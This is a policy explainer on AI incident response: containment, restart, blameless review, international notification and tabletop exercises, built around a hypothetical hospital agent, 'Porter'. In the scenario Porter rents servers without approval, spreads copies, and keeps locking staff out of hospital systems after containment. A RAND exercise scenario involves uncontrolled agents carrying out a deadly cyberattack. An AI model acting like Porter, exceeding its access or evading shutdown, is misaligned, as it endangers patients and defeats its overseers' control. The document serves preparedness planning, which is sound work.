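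Switching to another company's AI agent is quicker than going back to paper, but it may not work if hundreds of hospitals try it on the same morning. O'Brien and colleagues add that for some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, limiting AI's role from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

### Why an open-weight model leaves fewer options

Nearly all the developer's measures depend on customers reaching the model through the developer's servers. With an open-weight model, the developer has no accounts to suspend and no service to switch off. A 2024 article in Tech Policy Press describes the developer's tools for containing such a model as minimal or non-existent.

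The developer of a faulty open-weight model can publish a warning, release a corrected version and ask websites to stop offering the old one. These steps work better against unintended harm than against misuse, because a hospital whose agent is cancelling insulin orders will want to stop it, while a criminal will ignore the warning and keep the old version. But the developer may not know who has downloaded the model, so it may be unable to reach the hospital. A voluntary register of organisations that use open-weight models in critical services would help, like the ones that let car owners receive recall notices.

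Open-weight models also have an advantage in an emergency. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep using it when the developer withdraws a service, and a faulty update can't reach that copy until staff install it. But if copies of the model start running outside any cooperative user's control, only the owners of the servers they run on can stop them.

Withdrawing one hosted model may also achieve little if other models can do the same thing. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones and some from competitors, could produce the software attack demonstration that had worried the government. This limitation matters more for misuse, where a determined person can switch models, than for a fault in one company's update.

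### When regaining control is extremely costly or impossible

In the Porter case, Larkfield can still switch off its model. Gruetzemacher considers harder cases, and distinguishes catastrophes where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible.

Governments need a response plan for cases where regaining control of an AI system is extremely costly. Gruetzemacher sorts the containment measures in such a plan into three classes. Class 0 measures disrupt at most one data centre. Class 1 measures restrict computing or networks more widely, for example by shutting down a cloud provider's servers across a region. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as electricity. This could harm billions of people, so he suggests reserving them for cases where humanity is about to lose control of its future.

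These classes measure how much infrastructure responders disrupt, which can be a poor guide to how much harm the response causes. Switching off Larkfield's model would seem to be Class 0 because it requires no wider restrictions on infrastructure, but doing so without warning would kill ambulance patients. As more services come to depend on a few models, switching one off will become more like cutting off a utility.

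Gruetzemacher proposes that each class of containment should become available once the incident's damage roughly equals the damage the containment would do. This makes the response proportionate, but officials should go by the harm they forecast, as with escalation triggers. A rule based on past damage might permit a shutdown after 60 people had died and the copies had stopped, when it could no longer help anyone.

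No response plan can help if regaining control is impossible, so the useful work has to happen beforehand. Gruetzemacher wants experts to identify such scenarios and change the conditions that make them irreversible, for example by ensuring that people keep physical control over power supplies. The aim is to make recovery possible, even if it would be very costly.

This distinction helps people who plan investments more than people who respond to incidents. During an incident, nobody can be sure that recovery is impossible, and officials who wrongly believed it was might stop trying. Responders should therefore treat every actual incident as recoverable.

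Gruetzemacher also recommends preparing society for the harm that containment causes, with secure supplies of food, medicine and power. Leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown in time if they know people can survive it. The same logic applies on a smaller scale to Porter. If dispatchers could change to manual work in 15 minutes instead of two hours, switching the model off without warning would cause 12.7 deaths over 24 hours instead of 17.6. Gruetzemacher considers investments in this kind of preparation politically easier than slowing AI development, and they would also help in floods and cyberattacks. But they cost money, and he notes that no country has yet acted on research into feeding people after a global catastrophe.

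### Preserving evidence and switching the system back on

CoSAI advises responders to copy the evidence before they contain an incident. In the Porter case, copying 40 servers might take an hour, during which the lockout would cause 0.8 deaths on average. The provider should disconnect the servers first and copy them afterwards, even if that means losing some evidence.

Investigators need particularly complete records of AI systems. A model may answer the same request differently each time, so repeating Thursday night's instructions may not reproduce what Porter did. Investigators need the original instructions and outputs, the exact version of the model, and a log of every action Porter took in other systems.

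Once the copies have stopped, hospitals will want Porter back, and Larkfield will want its revenue. CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, with tests, closer monitoring and senior approval at the main stages. For Porter, the conditions might be:

- Engineers can explain the fault, and the AI Security Institute has tested the repair.
- The cloud provider's own records show that the copies have stopped.
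- Porter at first only suggests orders, and a pharmacist approves each one.
- Hospitals keep enough staff on duty to return to manual work within an hour.
- Larkfield can remove any single function within minutes.

The third condition resembles the restricted "safe mode" in which Gruetzemacher would restart systems until somebody has verified that the threat is gone.

A short trial can reliably detect only common faults. Suppose 30 hospitals use the repaired Porter for one night. If each has an independent 10% chance of a faulty cancellation, the chance that the trial reveals the problem is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If each has a 1% chance, that falls to about 26%. Larkfield would need about 300 hospital-nights to be 95% sure of detecting the rarer fault, so pharmacists should keep approving orders for at least ten nights at those 30 hospitals.

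Anthropic's models also returned in stages. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government first allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sent blocked requests to an older model. The filter also blocked more harmless programming requests than before.

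Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first because the government trusted its users. That order makes sense when the risk is misuse. After an accident, though, a trustworthy hospital is as exposed to a remaining fault as any other customer, so Porter should return first for tasks where a new mistake would do little damage, such as ordering stationery.

Restarting a system should require more agreement than stopping it. O'Brien and colleagues compare this with trials of Covid-19 vaccines, which a company or its independent safety board could pause when a participant fell ill. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to resume one of its paused trials. Such caution can keep a useful service off for too long, so the people who approve a restart should set a date for each decision.

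### Investigating without assigning blame

CoSAI recommends reviewing an incident within one to two weeks of its resolution, from the first sign of trouble to the repair. Reviewers should look for weaknesses in the organisation rather than for someone to blame. They need to know if an engineer saw an odd pattern of cancellations on Thursday night and went home, but she may not mention it if she expects to lose her job.

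Reviewers can still reach critical conclusions. Finding that one engineer could send an update to every hospital at once is more useful to Larkfield than finding that the engineer was careless, because it identifies a rule to change and not just a person to correct. Courts and regulators can decide separately who should pay compensation or face penalties.

Larkfield's staff may overlook faults in their own decisions. O'Brien and colleagues suggest inviting outside auditors or even competitors, who know the technology well. But a competitor might learn trade secrets or exaggerate Larkfield's mistakes, so an independent investigator should lead the review and write the conclusions.

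The result is an after-action report, a written record of what went wrong, with an owner and a deadline for each correction. For the Porter case, it might include these entries:

| Finding | Correction | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer could update every hospital at once | Send updates to five hospitals first and wait a day | Larkfield's head of engineering | 2 weeks |
| Porter could rent servers without approval | Require a person's approval for each rental | Larkfield's head of safety | 1 week |
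| Larkfield had no list of critical customers | Compile the list and update it weekly | Larkfield's head of sales | 1 month |
| Dispatchers needed two hours to change to manual work | Practise until the change takes 15 minutes | Ambulance services | 3 months |

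## Coordinating with other countries

British ministers can ration insulin without another government's help, but they can't stop Porter on their own. Larkfield's offices and engineers are in California, and the copies of Porter are running on servers in Virginia. At 7 a.m. on Friday in London, it is 11 p.m. on Thursday in California and 2 a.m. in Virginia, and many of the people Britain needs are asleep. Irish and Dutch hospitals are also losing orders, but none of the three governments knows the others have the same problem.

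A national protocol therefore has to set out how officials would get help from the country with power over the developer or the servers, and how they would warn countries where the harm might spread. It also has to cover the side effects of containment. If Larkfield switches off its model at Britain's request, ambulance dispatchers in other countries may lose it too and would need time to change to manual work.

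### What governments can agree in advance

The cheapest way for governments to prepare is to share a list of contacts, with each government naming an office that answers at any hour and can reach the minister in charge. Members of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, already keep 24-hour contact points. These could also take calls about AI emergencies if their staff had instructions for accidents that involve no crime.

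Governments can also agree on a notification form and on severity levels, so that a Dutch official who reads "level 4" knows what a British official meant. Nuclear regulators have shared a scale from 1 to 7 since 1990. Even with that scale, Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at 4, raised it to 5 a week later, and raised it to 7 only after a month. Countries that send notices about AI incidents should therefore give the range of severity levels they forecast, and no country should wait for a final rating before it warns others.

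Some emergency calls have to go to political leaders. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the British think tank Chatham House, recommends emergency back-channels like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline only works if both sides will talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Lines between technical officials may be more reliable, because answering one carries less political meaning.

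Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to keep draft agreements ready. One of their examples is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of refrigerant gases that warm the climate. An American-led draft existed years before countries were willing to adopt it. For AI, they suggest settling the main obligations first and putting the rest in modules that negotiators can adapt to the crisis.

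A draft agreement between Britain and the United States might let a named British official ask for particular servers to be disconnected and receive an answer within 30 minutes. It would leave blanks for the provider, the servers and the duration, to be filled in when needed. The United States would still need a power under its own law to compel the provider. The two countries already have an agreement that lets investigators in one demand data about serious crimes directly from companies in the other. That agreement took effect three years after they signed it in 2019, so negotiators can't wait for an emergency to start this work.

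### Lessons from three earlier crises

The Chatham House study starts from the view that binding global rules on AI are close to impossible while the United States and China put national advantage first. A crisis might briefly change that, so the study looks at how countries responded to three earlier crises.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset value and hurt all the major economies at once. Central banks and finance ministries already had the experts and the authority to act together. Governments then made the G20 group of large economies their main economic forum and created the Financial Stability Board to watch for new dangers. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, although the crisis had hurt them too.

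In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It hit over a third of the trusts that run Britain's public hospitals, and some trusts shut down their own systems because central advice hadn't reached them in time. Specialists in companies and government shared information informally, and an independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a web domain. Britain strengthened its cyber response afterwards, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism in place.

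During Covid-19, countries mostly improvised on their own. Wilkinson and colleagues blame this poor cooperation on disputes about the virus's origin, distrust of experts, a weak World Health Organization (WHO) and governments that put their own vaccine supplies first. The official death toll is over 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 to 36 million.

A study of three cases concludes that lasting cooperation is most likely when a crisis has a clear cause, harms all the major powers equally and falls in a field with working institutions. Because the cases were chosen for their differences, they can't show which condition matters most. But the Porter case would not meet the condition of equal harm, because the patients are in Europe and the company that would lose money from a shutdown is American. Britain should therefore get American commitments beforehand instead of relying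 on goodwill once a crisis has begun.

Most of the study is about the rules countries write after a crisis. Its most useful proposal for the first hours is a team of technical experts from allied countries' AI institutes. In the Porter case, British and American specialists could examine the logs together, and Larkfield's engineers would have to explain the fault only once.

### How the health and nuclear systems work

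Two treaties already require countries to warn each other about emergencies. The International Health Regulations, the WHO rules on reporting outbreaks, bind almost every country. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

| | Health regulations | Nuclear convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who must give notice | The country where the event occurs | The country whose facility or activity is involved |
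| What requires notice | A "yes" to two of four questions: is the impact serious, is the event unusual, could it spread abroad, could it lead to travel or trade restrictions? | A release of radioactive material that crosses or may cross a border and could affect safety in another country |
| Deadline | 48 hours to assess the event, then 24 hours to report it | "Forthwith" |
| Who receives the notice | WHO | The IAEA and the countries that may be affected |
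| Penalty for silence | None | None |

A few diseases always require notice under the health regulations, whatever the answers to the four questions. If the same questions applied to AI, the Porter case would clearly require notice, because the harm is serious, unusual and likely to spread. But the deadlines would be far too long, because together they allow 72 hours, as long as the whole hospital lockout lasted.

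WHO can also ask a government about unofficial reports, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. WHO used this power at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, its office in China found a public notice from Wuhan's health authority about unexplained pneumonia. WHO asked China for information the next day and received it on 3 January. But WHO could not force China to reveal more, and it didn't declare an international emergency until 30 January.

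Honest reporting can also hurt the country that reports. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa, against WHO's advice. A government that expects its leading AI company to lose foreign customers after a warning has a similar reason to delay issuing one. An AI agreement could require any country that blocks a product because of a warning to publish its reasons and review the ban within a week.

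The nuclear convention was a response to Chernobyl. Two days after the explosion, radiation set off alarms at a Swedish power station, and the Soviet Union still hadn't told other countries what had happened. Governments adopted the convention within five months. It leaves much to the judgement of the country responsible. In autumn 2017, for example, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, but no country gave notice. Researchers later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, and Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was the source. The levels elsewhere in Europe were harmless, so the convention may not have required a warning.

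### What carries over to AI

Both treaties require contact points that are always available, and both cover dangers that haven't yet harmed anyone abroad. An AI agreement should copy these features. It should also copy WHO's power to ask about unofficial reports, since a foreign hospital may notice a fault before the developer's government hears of it.

The nuclear convention also lists what a notice must contain, and most of the list has an equivalent for AI.

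| Nuclear notice | Equivalent notice for Porter |
|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | When Larkfield released the update, and what Porter is doing |
| Facility involved | The model, its version and the products built on it |
| Cause and likely development | The update is the suspected cause, and Porter could lock staff out of servers it manages |
| Amount and type of material released | Number of known copies, and the providers whose servers they use |
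| Weather and water conditions that affect the spread | Countries with Porter customers, and which customers let it manage servers |
| Protective measures taken or planned | Larkfield has suspended accounts and may switch off the model at 2 p.m. London time |

Other features of the treaties don't apply to AI. Sweden could measure Soviet fallout with its own instruments, and laboratories in many countries can identify a virus. Foreign governments have no comparable way to observe a model on Larkfield's servers, so they depend much more on the company and the US government.

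Governments license nuclear reactors and know where they are, but AI systems are harder to locate. Participants in The Future Society's London roundtable said that investigators often can't tell which system was involved in an incident, how it had been modified, or where else it is in use.

It is also unclear which country would have to report an AI incident. The Porter case occurs in the United States, where the model and its copies run, and in the three countries where patients lack insulin. The simplest rule would require any government that learns of a serious cross-border incident to report it. Duplicate notices would waste a little time, but two governments that each expected the other to report could lose a day.

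### Where things stand in December 2026

AI has no equivalent of WHO or the IAEA to receive such notices. The nearest candidate is the network of government AI safety institutes, which began in 2024 with nine countries and the European Union, but not China. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which reflects its focus on testing. Wilkinson and colleagues consider it the best host for joint response teams, but its members would first have to widen its mandate.

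The London roundtable was part of the Athens Roundtable, a series of conferences on AI and the law. Its proposals included compatible definitions of AI incidents and shared international incident databases. The Future Society says the ideas had notable support but weren't a consensus. Shared databases would help countries recognise a pattern over several weeks, but would do little on the first morning of an emergency, when officials need to phone each other.

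The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November, comes closer to an alert system. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), its signers are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The detailed wording is weaker, as the signers only recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They name no contact points and set no deadline for an alert.

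The Dutch government lists nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries but notes that others can still join. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. In the Porter case, the declaration would cover Britain and the Netherlands but not Ireland or the United States.

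The United States has been negotiating separately with China. In September it proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the presidents' summit that month ended without a formal AI agreement. But *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) says that the two leaders agreed on the alert system there, so the agreement was presumably informal. In November Bessent described a direct channel for "serious incidents", which is broader than the September proposal. The broader wording matters for unintended harm, because sixty deaths in hospitals might not count as a threat to national security.

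UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants an arrangement that includes everyone. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from each other. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, 2026), so most of the work will fall to his successor.

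### Whether to warn every country or only trusted ones

The case for warning every country is that victims may be anywhere. Suppose a Dutch wholesaler that uses Porter also supplies hospitals in Suriname. Suriname isn't among the listed signers of the Paris Call, but its patients need insulin as much as Dutch patients do. Countries that aren't warned would also have little influence on the rules that follow, as happened to poorer countries after 2008.

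Even rival countries have reasons to warn each other about AI accidents. If Porter began locking staff out of Chinese hospitals, Beijing might take it for an American cyberattack, and a quick call from Washington could prevent retaliation. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) report that experts see room for cooperation on shared vulnerabilities and crisis management, despite mistrust and American accusations that China has stolen AI technology. That mistrust could lead a government to dismiss a true warning as a trick.

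One reason to tell only trusted countries is that a detailed notice can help an attacker. If Larkfield reveals how Porter obtained other customers' access keys, a hostile government could use the same method before anyone fixes it. Developers will also say more to a small group, and a few institutes that already work together can act faster than the whole UN.

The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of recipients. If each government has an independent 1% chance of leaking a notice on the first day, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients and 86% with all 193 UN members. Officials should therefore write any warning sent to all countries as if it were public.

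This suggests sending two notices. On Friday morning, every country would get a short warning that Porter is cancelling medicine orders, with advice to revoke Porter's access and check stocks by hand. The technical details would go only to governments that can help stop the copies or repair the fault. A country outside that group could still ask for specific facts it needs to protect its own hospitals.

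Even the short warning would sometimes reveal a flaw that nobody can yet repair. Officials might then warn only the companies and governments working on the repair, but they should set a time limit, such as 12 hours, after which every country gets the warning. Without a limit, the government that knows most about the fault could keep postponing the warning while patients elsewhere go without insulin.

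## Designing and running a tabletop exercise

Officials and companies can test an emergency plan with a tabletop exercise, in which they talk through their decisions in a simulated crisis while an organiser gives them new pieces of information, called injects. They don't stop real servers or ration real insulin, so mistakes do little harm.

The main American manual is the Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). Its British counterpart is the Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024). Both are for emergencies in general, so planners have to adapt them to AI.

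### Tabletops, drills, war games and live exercises

| Type | What happens | Example from the Porter case | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | People look for a solution to one known problem | Lawyers work out how a minister could get servers stopped | Before there is a plan |
| Tabletop exercise | Players make decisions as a simulated crisis unfolds | Ministers and Larkfield decide whether to switch off the model | When nobody has tried the plan |
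| War game | An opposing team responds to the players' moves | When one cloud provider stops the copies, the team playing Porter starts more at another | When the plan seems sound |
| Drill | Staff carry out one task and compare the result with a standard | The provider disconnects 40 test servers within an hour | When a task has to be fast |
| Live exercise | People do their real jobs in a simulated emergency | Ambulance dispatchers work by hand for a morning | When the parts already work separately |

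Some organisers use "tabletop" for any discussion. Ready Scotland's *Exercise guidance* reserves the term for exercises with a timeline, which may run in real time or jump ahead.

The Cabinet Office calls a war game a "stress test" because its work is less military. A "red cell" plays the hazard and spends about a fifth of each turn presenting new problems. The responders spend the next three fifths reacting and arguing with the red cell, and everyone spends the last fifth drawing conclusions. This format suits scenarios in which an AI agent adapts when people try to contain it. But the red cell needs specialists who know what such an agent could plausibly do, or the responders will learn to counter an unrealistic one.

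A tabletop is a poor test of speed because participants only describe what they would do. A minister can "stop the servers" just by saying so, while a drill might show that the provider needs 90 minutes to find them. FEMA recommends a programme over several years in which each exercise builds on earlier ones. For AI, a government could use a tabletop to settle who decides, then drill the shutdown, and try a live exercise only when both work. *Cyber Incident Exercising CIE Technical Standard* (2023), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends live exercises mainly for mature organisations.

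### RAND's "Day After" format

RAND's "Day After" exercises are short tabletops, usually for senior people. Millot, Molander and Wilson's *“The Day After...” Study* (1993) used the format to examine the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. A later series on attacks against information systems, described in RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, brought together company representatives and senior security officials. According to the blog A Horse of Peas, the name reflects the idea that facing the day after a disaster makes players pay more attention to the day before it.

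*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a version for advanced AI that lasts two hours and requires no preparation from its 10 to 16 players.

1. The facilitator plays the US National Security Advisor, and the players act as the president's senior security officials.
2. An expert briefs them on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's, and answers their questions.
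3. The players discuss what is happening and what the president should do.
4. In a second turn, the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and they advise the president again.
5. The players look back at their first decisions. Some groups also "backcast", which means working out what the government could have done before the crisis to prevent or soften it.

In one scenario, a cyberattack of unknown origin has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. RAND ran this scenario four times with different groups. Notetakers recorded which judgements the players found critical and which capabilities and plans they wished they had.

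Shamir and colleagues used the format with 15 to 20 senior officials at a time in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The first turn involved a model from a government-funded developer, so officials had some leverage. The second turn removed that leverage by introducing an equally capable open-weight model from a competitor. The design is clever because players can't simply repeat their first plan.

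The short format makes it easier to recruit busy people and to compare several groups. But in both series, all the players represented the government, so nobody had to defend a company's interests or carry out an order. The short format is also better for finding missing plans than for testing a detailed one. If a government has a draft plan and wants to know whether a developer would follow it, it needs a longer exercise that includes the developer.

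### Choosing the decisions and the players

Organisers should first choose one or two decisions to test. The Cabinet Office tells planners to derive the scenario from the objectives. For the Porter case, the two decisions might be how to get the servers running the copies shut down and whether to switch off a model that ambulance dispatchers need.

Each decision then needs an objective that an observer can check. In FEMA's example, city staff must send a public alert within 15 minutes of learning about a chemical spill. An objective such as "improve coordination on AI" is useless because nobody can tell whether the players have met it.

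NCSC's *Effective steps to cyber exercise creation* advises organisations to write their response plan before the exercise, because otherwise they have nothing to test. A government with no AI plan could draft a two-page plan in a one-day workshop and test that. Even without a draft, it can learn from a "Day After" exercise, as long as it treats the result as a list of gaps and not a measure of readiness.

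The players should be the people who would make the decisions in a real emergency, including whoever is on call at night. In one of the four American sessions, only one of the twelve players was a current or former government official. Such a group can produce good ideas but can't show how a government would behave.

Organisers also have to make three choices about who takes part and who learns the results:

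- **Senior or working level.** Ministers and chief executives reveal how they would weigh lives, money and political risk. Working-level staff know whether the phone number is right and who can log in to the system. It makes sense to exercise the working level first, so that ministers don't spend their two or three hours discovering a wrong phone number.
- **One organisation or several.** A company on its own can speak freely about its weaknesses and arrange an exercise quickly. But most of the difficult moments in the Porter case come when one organisation needs something from another, so at least one exercise should include Larkfield, the cloud provider and the government.
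- **Open or confidential.** Publicity helps other countries learn and puts pressure on officials to correct faults. Confidentiality makes it easier for Larkfield to admit that it has never tested a shutdown. The Cabinet Office warns that too high a security classification limits who can attend, while too low a one can hinder discussion. A good compromise is to keep the discussion private, attribute no remarks to individuals, and publish the main findings with the names of the organisations that must act on them.

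### Setting the severity before writing the events

A scenario is better when its writers first decide how severe the emergency should be and then write events that would produce that severity. A common alternative is to start with an alarming event and add details. The impact criteria in the UK register are useful for setting the severity because they cover several kinds of harm. The Cabinet Office's sample exercise uses a reasonable worst-case scenario from the classified assessment behind the register.

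For the Porter case, the target is an overall impact score of 4, as in the earlier scoring. The scenario writer sets a target score for each dimension and chooses an event that would produce that score.

| Dimension | Target score | Event in the scenario | What players learn on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential services | 4 | Hospital and payment systems fail nationwide | Surgeons cancel operations and card payments stop |
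| Human welfare | 3 | Late treatment kills 60 people and harms 150 over three days | No deaths yet, but a forecast of 20 a day |
| Economy | 3 | Losses reach £600 million | The Treasury estimates losses of £8 million an hour |
| Behaviour | 2 | People queue for cash and avoid hospitals | Police report queues outside banks |
| International order | 1 | Governments argue about a shutdown | Dublin asks why nobody warned it |

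The writer should then check that the events last long enough. If the harm builds up at a constant rate, casualties take about 39 hours to reach 81, the minimum for a score of 3, and deaths take about 49 hours to reach 41. If engineers could restore everything in 12 hours, there would be about 10 deaths and 25 casualties, and human welfare would score only 2. The scenario therefore has to explain why ordinary repairs don't work. In this case, the remaining copies keep locking the systems that staff restore.

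Without this check, players may face only an ordinary outage. If one hospital loses its records for an afternoon, it should call its IT department, and ministers would learn little from the exercise. An event that scores 5 on everything can be equally unhelpful, because players may agree at once that any measure is justified. The best scenarios force a difficult choice, such as whether to switch off Larkfield's model.

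Players shouldn't see the target score, because rating the incident is part of their job. The target also describes what happens if the response fails, so good decisions should reduce the harm.

### Preparing the injects and the staff

Each inject needs a purpose and an expected response. FEMA recommends that organisers list each inject's time, sender, recipient, message and objective. They should also prepare spare injects in case players don't respond as expected. For example, if Larkfield decides not to phone the government, a hospital could raise the alarm instead.

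Organisers also need a sheet of fixed facts about the scenario, which FEMA calls the "ground truth". The sheet is especially important for AI exercises because players will ask what the agent can do, and organisers must answer consistently. The sheet for Porter would list how many copies exist, whose access keys they use and what would stop them. An engineer from outside the exercise should check it, since players may lose interest if Porter does something impossible.

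The facilitator presents the injects and keeps the discussion on the decisions being tested. The facilitator can be an insider, who knows the procedures, or an outsider, who can more easily interrupt a minister. Neither Larkfield nor the department that expects to lead the response should provide the facilitator, because both have an interest in looking competent. Two or three observers take notes without joining in. Other staff can play absent parties, such as journalists and the American government.

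Planning a tabletop exercise takes longer than running it. In a sample timetable from the Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice* templates, the exercise takes place eight weeks after the first planning meeting, and the report follows one to two weeks later.

### A half-day exercise on the Porter case

The exercise, called Heron, runs from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. Its name gives no hint of the cause. It has three objectives:

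1. By 10 a.m., every player names the same person as head of the government's response. The facilitator checks by asking them to write the name on a card.
2. Within 25 minutes of inject 3, the cloud provider receives a request to stop the servers that it is willing to carry out, or the players establish that nobody in the room can compel it.
3. Within 25 minutes of inject 4, somebody with the authority to do so decides whether and when to switch off the model, after hearing how long ambulance dispatchers need.

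Each of the ten players receives a private brief. Some briefs create conflicts of interest, and others contain facts that someone else needs.

| Role | Private brief |
|---|---|
| Cabinet Office minister, chairing COBR | Last week you announced a contract to put Larkfield's model in every department |
| Cabinet Office duty director | You can declare an AI emergency if the minister is out of reach |
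| Senior health department official | The insulin reserve will last until Sunday evening |
| AI Security Institute technical lead | Your team tested the model in spring, but not this update |
| National Cyber Security Centre incident manager | You see no intruder but can't rule one out |
| Ambulance control manager | Your dispatchers need two hours to change to manual work |
| Hospital chief executive | You can revoke Porter's access, but your pharmacy has no printed stock list |
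| Larkfield's incident commander | An engineer noticed strange cancellations on Thursday night and went home |
| Larkfield's chief executive | Investors decide on Monday whether to put £2 billion into the company |
| Cloud provider's duty manager | Your lawyers want a written order, and one of the 40 servers may belong to a hospital |

After a 20-minute briefing, the facilitator presents the injects. The scenario clock runs faster than the real one.

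| No. | Real time | Scenario time | Recipient and message | Decision it forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 | Friday, 7.15 a.m. | Larkfield's commander: Porter is cancelling medicine orders at sixty hospitals, even though you suspended their accounts | Whether to phone the government now |
| 2 | 9.40 | Friday, 8 a.m. | Health official and duty director: sixty hospitals are short of insulin, and Dublin reports the same problem | Whether to declare an AI emergency, and who leads |
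| 3 | 10.00 | Friday, 9.30 a.m. | Cloud provider: Larkfield asks you to stop 40 servers | Whether to stop them without a legal order |
| 4 | 10.25 | Friday, noon | Everyone: Porter has locked staff out of hospital and payment systems | Whether to switch off the model, and when |
| 5 | 11.05 | Saturday, 7 a.m. | Everyone: 12 people have died, and restored systems are locking again | Whether to make emergency regulations |
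| 6 | 11.30 | Saturday, 10 a.m. | Everyone: Larkfield says the copies have gone, but the provider has found three unexplained servers | Whether hospitals can reconnect Porter |

There is a 15-minute break at 10.50. The debrief starts at 11.55, which leaves plenty of time to discuss what happened.

The players' choices may conflict with the script. If the provider stops all 40 servers at inject 3, the lockout still happens because Larkfield's list was incomplete, a fact already on the ground truth sheet. If the players switch off the model at inject 4, the facilitator uses another version of inject 5, in which no new systems are locking, but an ambulance patient has died after a delay and Larkfield wants to switch the model back on. The players then have to decide whether to keep it off.

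Every exercise message begins with "EXERCISE, EXERCISE, EXERCISE. HERON", the format NCSC recommends so that nobody mistakes a message for a real one. Organisers should also keep the messages out of ordinary inboxes. If a hospital lets an AI agent read its email, the agent might act on a pretend instruction to revoke Porter's access and cause a real outage.

Some players will object that the scenario is unrealistic. NCSC advises organisers to tell players beforehand not to "fight the scenario", and to give them a way to ask the organisers questions during play. Players should also expect to make decisions with incomplete information, as they would in a real emergency.

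### What the observers record

Observers fill in one sheet for each inject. Here is an invented example for inject 3.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Stop the 40 servers |
| Time of inject and decision | 10.00 and 10.26 |
| Time taken and target | 26 minutes, target 25 |
| Who claimed authority, and on what basis | The minister, as chair of COBR; the provider's duty manager, under the customer contract |
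| Who made the decision | The provider's duty manager |
| Information missing | Whether a hospital owned any of the servers |
| Who had it, or could have found it | The provider's billing team, which nobody called |
| What players assumed instead | That none of the servers belonged to a hospital |
| Effect on the decision | The provider delayed while the players debated the risk |

The line about authority is the most revealing, because the minister and the duty manager both thought they were in charge. COBR can't give the provider orders, so in a real emergency the minister might have announced a server shutdown while the provider was still waiting for its lawyers.

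The 26 minutes are probably an underestimate. Everyone was already awake and in the room, while the real duty manager would receive the request at 4:30 a.m. in Virginia. Observers should add an estimate of the time needed to reach each person, which a later drill can test.

### From the debrief to the next exercise

The debrief should start as soon as play ends, while people still remember why they made their choices. The Cabinet Office suggests asking what went well and why, what went badly and why, and what needs to happen next. Junior players should speak first, because they may be reluctant to contradict a minister who has just praised the response. The facilitator should say that the exercise tests the plan, not the individuals. A second meeting a few weeks later lets people review the evidence more calmly.

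The organisers then write the after-action report. For each problem, FEMA wants them to compare what happened with what should have happened and look for the underlying cause. In the example, the provider was slow because nobody could say which customers owned the servers. To correct this, the provider's head of operations might make ownership records available to the duty manager within six weeks. A drill in week seven could then test whether the duty manager can find the owners of 40 servers in ten minutes.

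FEMA also recommends a meeting where participants agree on corrections, who is responsible for each, and deadlines. Larkfield can use this meeting to correct mistakes, but also to weaken uncomfortable findings, so the lead observer should keep the original sheets and note in the report any finding that Larkfield disputes.

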